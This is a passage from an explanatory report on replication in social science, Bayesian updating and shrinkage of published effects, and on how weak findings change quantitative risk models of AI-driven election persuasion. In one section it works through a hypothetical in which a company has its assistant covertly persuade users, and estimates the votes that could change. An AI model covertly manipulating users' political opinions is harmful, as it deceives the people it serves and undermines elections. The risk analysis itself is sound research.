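The largest such record comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that SCORE's founder, Adam Russell, had imagined a kind of credit score for science. Tyner and colleagues retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and published the results in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They used the original materials where they could, and independent reviewers checked each plan in advance.

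Replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction, the usual test of success, for 55.1% of claims. Giving each paper equal weight lowers the figure to 49.3%, because some papers supplied several claims.

| Discipline | Papers retested | Replicated | Median *r*, original | Median *r*, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | .24 | .10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | .28 | .13 |
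| Education | 13 | 63.1% | .15 | .11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | .16 | .05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | .29 | .11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | .10 | .03 |
| All | 164 | 49.3% | .25 | .10 |

The differences in replication rates between disciplines could easily be due to chance. Psychology findings replicated about as often as those from the other disciplines, so there is no reason to distrust a finding just because it comes from a psychologist.

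In 9.7% of papers, the replication produced a significant result with the opposite pattern. If an effect doesn't exist, chance should produce such a result only about 2.5% of the time. Some of the failures therefore probably reflect differences between the two studies, such as different participants or procedures, and not just flukes in the original.

Earlier projects had similar results. A 2015 project on psychology papers had a lower success rate of 36%, according to *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025). *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments* (2018) reports that 13 of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* replicated, with effects about half the original size. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested 26 experiments that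 had recruited through Mechanical Turk, and 14 replicated. Paid online samples therefore don't seem much worse than laboratory ones. Most AI persuasion experiments also use paid online samples.

Whether it is bad that only half of findings replicate depends on what people want from research. Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, points out that nobody knows the best rate, and that researchers who explore risky ideas should expect failures. In the forecasting studies Rubin reviewed, people overestimated the rate by about 13 percentage points. But a threat model uses findings as premises, so they need to be more reliable than they would for exploratory research.

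### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other definitions of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose a study finds that the data-centre campaign's posts raised agreement by 0.5 SD, and a much larger replication finds 0.2 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.3. The replication succeeds by the usual definition, because the effect is significant and in the same direction. It also succeeds by the most generous definition, which pools both studies and checks whether the combined effect is significant. It fails by the strictest, which requires the original estimate to fall inside the replication's confidence interval.

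The generous definition includes the original result in the evidence used to judge whether it replicated. The strict definition is harder to meet when replications are larger, because their confidence intervals are narrower. It also counts a replication as a failure if it finds a much bigger effect than the original did.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that only two comparisons match what researchers usually claim: whether the result is significant again and whether the effect is about as large. The other 11 measure different things, so a median across all 13 isn't very meaningful. For a threat model, the size of the effect is usually more useful than whether the finding counts as replicated.

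Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object to average replication rates altogether. A rate of 50% could mean that every finding has an even chance of replicating, or that half the findings always replicate and the other half never do. With only one yes-or-no result per finding, we can't tell which is true. This is a good reason not to treat SCORE's average as the probability that any particular finding will replicate, though it is still a useful warning against assuming that published findings usually replicate.

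### Updating with Bayes' rule

If 49% of findings replicate, the share that are true could be much higher, because a replication can miss a real effect. Suppose false findings replicate 5% of the time. If true findings replicate 90% of the time, about 52% of the findings are true. If true findings replicate only 65% of the time, about 74% are true.

The lower figure may be more realistic for SCORE. Its replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as those originally published, but a simple test on its median replication sample of 545 would detect a true correlation of .10 only about 65% of the time.

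Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular finding is true after someone has tried to replicate it. For a successful replication, the formula is:

probability true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

The prior is the probability that a finding is true before the replication. Among 1,000 findings with a prior of 50%, 500 are true and 500 are false. With 90% power, 450 of the true findings replicate. With a 5% false-positive rate, 25 of the false ones also replicate. A finding that replicates therefore has a 450 in 475 chance of being true, or about 95%. Of the 525 findings that don't replicate, 50 are true, or about 10%.

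If the true effects are smaller than the replicators expected and power is only 50%, 250 true findings fail to replicate along with 475 false ones. A finding that fails to replicate then still has about a 35% chance of being true. The last row below shows a study with 30 people in each group and a true effect of 0.2 SD.

| Power | Probability true after success | Probability true after failure |
|---|---|---|
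| 90% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| 12% | 70.6% | 48.1% |

Only half of the false positives would point in the original direction, so a false-positive rate of 2.5% is more accurate than 5%. Using the lower rate makes a successful replication somewhat more convincing and hardly changes the effect of a failed one.

Even odds are a reasonable starting point for a finding with one significant study behind it. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, had researchers bet on the replication of 44 psychology studies and used the market prices to estimate the probability that the hypotheses were true. The median was 9% before the original study and 56% after it. It rose to 98% after a successful replication and fell to 6% after a failed one. But the estimates after the original study ranged from 10% to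 97%, so a reader who knows something about a particular finding has reason to adjust from the median.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that when a result only just reaches significance (*p* = 0.05), a replication of the same size succeeds only 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the field. In experimental economics, which has the highest success rate of the three fields, a successful replication lowers the probability that the true effect is close to zero from 16% to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. Failure changes the probability little because three in four such replications would fail anyway.

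They also found that the expected replication rate in experimental economics rises only from 19% to 25% as *p* falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so the correction to Salvi and colleagues' *p*-value makes little difference.

The calculation treats a finding as either true or false, and "true" means only that the effect exists, not that the researchers explained it correctly. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a design flaw. Asch's experiment has replicated for decades without settling how many participants believed the wrong answers they gave.

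### Shrinking a published effect

Very few effects in social science are exactly zero, so it is often better to ask how large an effect is than whether it exists. Statistically significant results from small studies usually overstate the effect, as in the earlier example with 30 people per group. This is called the winner's curse.

The distortion gets much worse as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites calculations by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power. Statistically significant results from such a study would exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction.

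Shrinkage corrects for this by moving a published effect towards the effect that a reader would have expected without the study. How far it moves depends on the study's standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample:

shrunken effect = expected effect + weight × (published effect − expected effect)

weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

Here, "spread" is the standard deviation of true effects across similar studies. Suppose that messages like the data-centre posts have an average effect of 0.1 SD, with a spread of 0.2 SD, and a new study reports 0.55 SD. If the study had 30 people per group, its standard error is about 0.26 SD and the weight on its result is 0.375, so the best guess for the true effect is about 0.27 SD. With 400 people per group, the weight is 0.89 and the best guess is 0.50 SD.

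The expected effect shouldn't come from the same inflated literature, and even a meta-analysis may overstate it. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kvarven and colleagues of 15 psychology topics with both a meta-analysis and a large replication across many laboratories. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, and three standard corrections for publication bias didn't eliminate the difference.

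Some of that gap may have other causes, since a meta-analysis covers many procedures and a replication project usually tests one. But the gap is still a reason to think the average effects reported for corrections and the foot-in-the-door technique are probably too large.

A cruder method is to multiply every published effect by the ratio found in earlier replications. SCORE's median correlations imply a factor of 0.4, and Holzmeister and colleagues' online experiments imply 0.45. But in the online experiments that replicated, the new effects were about 70% of the original size, while in those that didn't, they were about 3% to 5%. Halving every published effect would therefore understate the first group's effects and greatly overstate the second's.

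Estimates from the largest AI persuasion experiments need much less shrinkage than those from a typical published study, because with tens of thousands of participants, chance can explain little of a nine-point average shift. The shift might still be smaller outside the experiment, and shrinkage for sampling error doesn't correct for that.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

People can predict moderately well which findings will replicate, so some findings must be more likely to replicate than others. SCORE tested Replication Markets, in which participants traded on whether claims would replicate, and repliCATS, in which groups discussed each claim before forecasting. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median accuracy of 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. With both methods, a claim that replicated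 received a higher forecast than one that didn't about 76% of the time. The test covered only 37 replications, so the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Holzmeister and colleagues found a clearer difference at the extremes. Of the 12 studies that traders rated most likely to replicate, 83% did, compared with 33% of the 12 rated least likely.

A forecast is much weaker evidence than a replication, however. If a forecaster is right three times out of four, a favourable forecast raises a finding's chance of replicating from 50% to 75%, whereas a successful replication with 90% power raises its chance of being true from 50% to about 95%. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, also conclude that running a replication is far more informative than forecasting its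 result. In their test on classic findings in social psychology and decision-making, market prices correlated with outcomes at only .43.

Machines did worse in SCORE itself. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that three AI systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science then held a three-round public competition and graded each forecast by its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

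No team beat a score of 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that eight of 15 teams beat it in the final round, which used 41 claims about health behaviour. Of the claims the models rated most likely to replicate, 61% did, compared with 29% of those rated least likely. The models can identify some weak findings, but many overestimated the chance that their top-rated claims would replicate. The centre had suggested that scores should be consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction becomes a practical way to evaluate research.

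A simple calculation based on the original studies' *p*-values can also predict replication well. Vu and Faridani's forecasts, made this way, had smaller squared errors than prediction markets. Their results suggest that a finding from a single study in experimental economics needs a *p*-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of succeeding in a replication of the same size.

### Reading null findings

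SCORE left out claims that an effect doesn't exist, so its 49% doesn't measure how often null findings hold up. The same arithmetic still applies to them. In the table of probabilities, a null result from a study with 30 people in each group barely lowers the probability that a small effect exists, while one from a study with 90% power lowers it a lot.

Shrinkage can also increase an estimate. If a reader expects an effect of 0.1 SD and the small study finds exactly zero, the formula gives about 0.06 SD.

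The confidence interval around a null result shows how large an effect the result rules out. In Velez and colleagues' covert persuasion experiment, the interval's upper limit was 0.069 SD. Eady and colleagues' study of Russian posts rules out much less, because for most measures it could exclude only relationships larger than 0.2 SD. But even a precise null is strong evidence only for the setting tested, which in Velez and colleagues' experiment was passing remarks about basic income.

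A null result is more likely to hold generally if researchers find it again under different conditions. The two experiments that switched off feed algorithms, one on Meta's platforms and one on X, make it less likely that the first null result was specific to one company or one election. But both changed only individual users' feeds, so repeating the design on a third platform wouldn't show what happens when a platform changes its algorithm for everyone.

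## How a weak finding changes a risk estimate

When a finding fails to replicate, the risk estimate from a threat model that used it may halve, fall by a quarter or hardly change, depending on how the threat model combines its parts.

### Chains and routes

Suppose a campaign that runs months before an election does harm only if readers believe its claim, keep believing it after newspapers correct it, and vote differently as a result. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If new evidence halves the chance of any one step, the chance of harm also halves, to 6.25%.

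Suppose an operator has two independent ways to swing the same election, faking a majority online and sending voters to a persuasive chatbot, and each has a 10% chance of working. The operator fails only if both fail, so the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Halving one route's chance of working lowers the risk to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, about a quarter less. Even if research proved that nobody follows fake majorities, the 10% risk from the chatbot would remain.

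The effect on the total risk also depends on which route the evidence weakens. If one route has a probability of 30% and another 2%, the total is 31.4%. Halving the smaller probability lowers the total to 30.7%, while halving the larger lowers it to 16.7%.

A single finding is rarely the only support for a step. Suppose a step has an 80% chance of happening if a certain finding is true and a 30% chance if it is false, because other evidence also supports the step. If the finding is 50% likely to be true, the step has a 55% chance. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a failed replication with good statistical power lowered a finding's probability from 50% to about 10%, which would lower the step's chance to 35%. An 80% drop in the finding's probability therefore reduces the probability of the step, and of any chain that contains it, by only about a third.

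### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain works only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate the steps separately and then multiply, which gives the wrong result if the steps share a cause.

For example, suppose the public is equally likely to be trusting or wary. Each of the campaign's three steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the public is trusting and a 20% chance if it is wary. The chance that all three succeed is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%. Someone who estimates each step separately will give each a 50% chance and multiply to get 12.5%. That is too low because a public that believes the claim will probably also ignore the correction.

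When steps share a cause, evidence about one step also changes the estimates for the others. If experiments showed that readers didn't believe the campaign's claim, the chance that the public is trusting would fall from 50% to 20%, and the chance of each other step would fall from 50% to 32%. That would lower the estimated risk in any other threat model that used those steps.

When either of two routes can lead to harm, a shared cause makes the total risk lower than it would be if the routes were independent. If each route has a 10% chance of succeeding and they always succeed or fail together, the total risk is 10% instead of 19%.

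Evidence that people are wary can lower one risk while raising another. A fake consensus works on trusting people, whereas a general collapse of trust needs suspicious ones. If only one of the two can happen and each has a 10% chance, the total risk is 20%. The evidence might cut the chance of a fake consensus to 5% and raise the chance of a collapse of trust to 13%, for a total of 18%. Someone who updated only the first estimate would put the total at 15%.

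### A small effect on many voters

In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, one overt conversation changed support for a basic-income proposal by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of covert persuasion changed it by 1 point. The example below applies both effects to an election with 10 million voters. It uses invented figures for reach, with 5% of voters having the overt conversation and half using an assistant instructed to persuade them covertly.

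| | Overt conversation | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached (invented) | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Effect | 21 points | 1 point |
| Changed votes | 105,000 | 50,000 |
| 95% interval | 84,500 to 124,500 | −80,000 to +185,000 |
| Changed votes if a third of the effect persists | 35,000 | |

The overt conversation has 21 times the effect, but covert persuasion could change more votes. People have to choose to have an overt conversation, and about two-thirds of its effect may fade within weeks, judging by other experiments. A company can give the covert instruction to every copy of its assistant and keep it running until election day. The 1-point estimate for covert persuasion already includes people whose assistant never mentioned the subject, so it doesn't need to be reduced again to account for them.

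The interval for covert persuasion is so wide that the instruction might have lost the company votes. The experiment's three-question attitude index gives a more precise estimate. It shifted by 0.034 SD, which would move about 1.4 people in 100, or 68,000 of the 5 million, if opinion were evenly split. The interval runs from zero to about 138,000 people.

Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two, so 50,000 changed votes would close a gap of 100,000, or 1% of the votes cast. Closing a gap of 200,000 would take an effect twice as large as the best estimate. If we take the estimate and its uncertainty at face value, there is still about a 23% chance that the true effect is that large. A tiny estimated effect can therefore matter at scale, partly because an imprecise measurement leaves room for a larger one.

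Both totals are probably too high for a real election. The assistant argued against each participant's existing view, so the effects apply to voters who initially disagree with the company. If half the voters already agree with it, both totals roughly halve. The example also treats a survey answer about basic income as a vote, but Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The scenario also requires the company to control an assistant that half the electorate uses, decide to abuse it and escape notice, and it requires the race to be close.

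### A six-step method for estimating risk

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long combined estimates like these in formal risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt their methods to AI in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Modellers combine types of attacker, target and method, then keep the combinations that are plausible and in which AI would make a difference. For cyberattacks, this meant selecting from about 560 combinations.
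2. Break each scenario into numbers: how many actors would try, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. The chance of success is itself a set of steps and routes, which the modellers combine as in the examples above.
3. Estimate each number without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on standard tests.
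5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change each number. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers with the others, and then revise them.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each number from the experts' ranges and calculates the total, which produces a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure.

Suppose ten groups each run four influence campaigns a year, and each campaign must get through three steps, with a 12.5% chance of success overall. On average, five succeed. If AI makes the posts more believable and raises the chance of passing one step from 50% to 60%, six succeed. If AI instead lets each group run eight campaigns, ten succeed, although nobody has become easier to persuade. The last figure holds only if the extra campaigns do as well as the first ones, which is doubtful because they all compete for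 the same readers' attention.

Contested findings can enter at nearly every step. The most surprising errors may come from step 2, where modellers decide what has to happen for the harm to occur. Murray and colleagues advise leaving out anything the scenario doesn't need to succeed. Someone who wrongly believed that a campaign works only on people in echo chambers might add that as a condition. If 5% of the public met it, the estimated risk would fall to a twentieth, so overstating the importance of echo chambers would make the threat look far too small.

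In step 3, modellers need a baseline for campaigns without AI, and must decide how much weight to give the Russian campaign of 2016, whose effects researchers couldn't detect. In step 4, they might pick a poor indicator because it is easy to collect, such as a count of a chatbot's manipulative phrases.

The experts in step 5 rely on their own beliefs about how people behave. An expert who still believes that corrections usually backfire will give a high probability that a false belief survives a newspaper's correction. The method asks for written reasons, so a colleague can object. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave a cybersecurity specialist to review, and the specialist disputed all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one specialist, in a field with good records of past attacks.

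Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each one easier to compare with published experiments. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model will miss some of the ways things happen in reality, and that experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same small step. A broader question, such as "Will this campaign change the result?", is hard to answer, but experts can draw on everything they know about elections.

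Murray and colleagues think the method also suits harmful manipulation, because manipulation has an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Measuring the harm may be harder than they suggest. A ransom payment has a value in dollars, but people would disagree about how much harm is done by changing 50,000 votes through deception. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market, and a gradual loss of public trust seems closer to that kind of harm.

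A companion report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one scenario that nine human experts assessed, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. If the same is true of influence campaigns, the number of operators and the size of their audiences may be harder to agree on than the psychology. The report advises against using its exact figures for decisions and presents them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

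### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when one input varies across its plausible range and the others stay fixed. The overt campaign above changed 35,000 votes after its effect faded. The table varies each input in turn and adds personalisation, which the original calculation left out.

| Input | Range | Changed votes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who have the conversation | 1% to 8% | 7,000 to 56,000 |
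| Share of the effect that persists | 15% to 42% | 15,750 to 44,100 |
| Immediate effect | 16.9 to 24.9 points | 28,200 to 41,500 |
| Extra persuasion from personal data | 0% to 7.5% | 35,000 to 37,600 |

The lowest value for reach is roughly the share of people who started chatting after seeing Chen and colleagues' paid invitation, and the highest is the share of American adults who told Pew they had used a chatbot for election information. Neither figure measures how many voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot, so the true range may be wider. The ranges for persistence and personalisation come from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

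Because the estimate multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in any of them causes a 10% error in the total. The rows differ only because researchers know some inputs much better than others. Settling the dispute about personalisation would hardly narrow this estimate, although the topic has attracted much research and public worry. A field study of how many people accept a campaign's invitation would narrow it far more. Murray and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis this way to decide which experiments are worth running.

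Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. The total is about 2,500 votes with every input at its low end and about 90,000 with every input at its high end. Both extremes are unlikely, so the simulation in step 6 draws all the inputs at once.

The ranges in the table cover only the routes to harm that the modeller thought of. To account for others, risk modellers can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm comes about in some way outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, which probably makes the estimate too low for a technology as new as AI persuasion.

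### Harm to a few people

Multiplying an average effect by the number of people reached gives the total change in votes, even if a few people account for most of it. An average is much less useful for estimating severe harm to a few people.

Suppose a chatbot leads one in every 100,000 users into violence or financial ruin. With 10 million users, it harms 100 people. An experiment with 3,000 users would have only a 3% chance of including one such case. If the experiment finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 people harmed. Police reports, court cases and complaints to the company are better places to look for harm this rare, though they may miss victims who never realise that a chatbot influenced them.

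Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method. The ranges their experts gave cover uncertainty about the average outcome, so the model probably understates the total risk when a few extreme cases cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those cases separately.

An average success rate can understate the risk when an operator needs to persuade only one official. Suppose 100 officials could each approve a contract, and one would always be fooled while the other 99 never would. An operator who approaches an official at random has a 1% chance of success, but one who can work out which official to approach will succeed every time. A risk estimate therefore needs evidence on how well operators can find such a person, and on whether a colleague must also approve the decision.

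Averaging test scores can also hide an AI system's rare failures. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on the four risks in the EU's code of practice, including harmful manipulation. They reworded each test item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of its average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. But the worst response often matters more than the average, because an operator can reword a request until the model complies.

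### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

People who conclude that a risk is tiny may have made a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be larger than the risk they calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance it is flawed)

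In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that between one and ten in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In work on AI persuasion, the flaw might be a background theory that is wrong about how people form beliefs, a model built on that theory that omits a route, or a calculation error like the one that Salvi and colleagues had to correct in their *P*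 value.

Suppose an analyst argues that average effects are tiny, so covert persuasion has a one in 10,000 chance of changing a particular election. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of changing the election would then be 2%, the overall estimate rises to about one in 480. The same doubt raises a moderate estimate only slightly. If the analyst's estimate were 12.5%, and the chance would be 20% if the argument were flawed, the overall estimate would be 13.3%.

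Ord and colleagues accept that, for most estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the analyst thought. The exception is extremely low estimates, which have almost no room to fall. Most of the estimates in this debate are moderate, so doubts about the underlying psychology can move them in either direction.

The formula also needs a figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, and usually nobody has good evidence for one. A worried reader can choose 2% and a relaxed one 0.02%. A better response is to look for a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Two surveys of paid online participants would share weaknesses, but a survey and an analysis of real election results might not.

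How much doubt is acceptable depends on the stakes. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper on whether a particle collider could cause a global disaster, points out that researchers normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right. But a 1% chance of error is alarmingly high when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe. A manipulated election is serious but not on that scale, so it doesn't justify the same pursuit of one-in-a-million possibilities.

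### Whether to wait for better evidence

Policymakers rarely need an exact probability, so a weak finding matters to them mainly when it changes whether a measure is worth its cost. Suppose a successful campaign would do $1 billion of damage and a safeguard would halve the chance of success. At a risk of 12.5%, the safeguard prevents $62.5 million of expected damage. If a failed replication halves the risk estimate, that figure falls to about $31 million. A safeguard that costs $10 million is worthwhile under either estimate, but one that costs $50 million is worthwhile only under the original.

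*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting measures that commit them heavily. It also calls for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Such research is sensible for influence campaigns because people spread propaganda long before chatbots existed, and a law that restricts AI may achieve little if the people running them can do nearly as well without it.

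*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies selectively disclose what they know about their products. Harms that are hard to measure get less research, and unprecedented ones leave no record until they happen. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

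The complaint about hard-to-measure harms applies to AI persuasion. Researchers can measure the effect of a ten-minute conversation in a week, but would need years to find out how an AI companion changes someone's opinions. The historical comparison is less convincing. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and fossil fuels, which turned out to be dangerous, but don't compare them with technologies whose feared harms never appeared, so their examples can't show how often early alarm is right.

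The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, report incidents or monitor how people use their products. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost less.

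The small measured gain from personalisation is a fair argument against a substantive rule banning personalised political messages from chatbots. The case for a process rule requiring reports on how often a chatbot discusses elections, and under what instructions, doesn't depend on any psychological finding. Those reports would help fill the largest gap in the sensitivity analysis.

Many supporters of evidence-based policy agree with the other camp that companies should test models before release, monitor their effects afterwards and let outside researchers examine them. The two camps disagree mainly about what governments should do before that evidence is available. Casper and colleagues also address the objection that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed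 to work.

People also disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often link social media to harm, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Reviewers tend to trust the trials more and often conclude that the concerns are overstated. Trials are better at separating cause from coincidence, but they can miss effects on a platform as a whole, as the feed experiments can.

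A fixed standard of evidence also gives companies a reason to keep researchers out. The University of Cambridge describes a proposal by Amy Orben and Nathan Matias to remove that incentive for digital technology in general. Panels of experts or members of the public would set the amount of evidence needed before anyone could start testing a remedy. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, less evidence would be needed.

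### The cost of false alarms

Acting on a threat that turns out to be small wastes money and may restrict useful products. Warnings about manipulation can also make people doubt things that are true.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested misinformation interventions on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw realistic social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant. The researchers also designed gentler versions, such as coverage explaining that most people see little misinformation, but these did no better.

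The wording of a warning can still matter. In an experiment from *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner about the reputation of sources lowered the average trust rating of accurate search results from 2.72 to 2.47. Google's milder banner, which stated only that results were changing quickly, had no detectable effect.

Even a small loss of trust can outweigh the benefit of a warning, because most news is true. In the earlier example, someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones. If a warning makes that person 5 percentage points less likely to believe each story, they will believe, on average, 0.25 fewer false stories and 4.75 fewer true ones. The warning does more good than harm only if believing a false story is more than 19 times as damaging as rejecting a true one. That may be so for a fake message from a bank, but probably not for most political news.

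Hoes and colleagues also found that most of the posts had no effect on people's general trust in institutions. When they questioned the American participants again a week later, the effects on both true and false claims had disappeared. A single false alarm therefore probably does little lasting damage. But nobody has tested what years of warnings about AI manipulation would do, and one of the threat models above is that awareness of AI fakes will destroy trust in genuine speech. Companies can remove fake accounts and report on their chatbots without telling the public to doubt what it reads, so those measures need less evidence than a public warning campaign.
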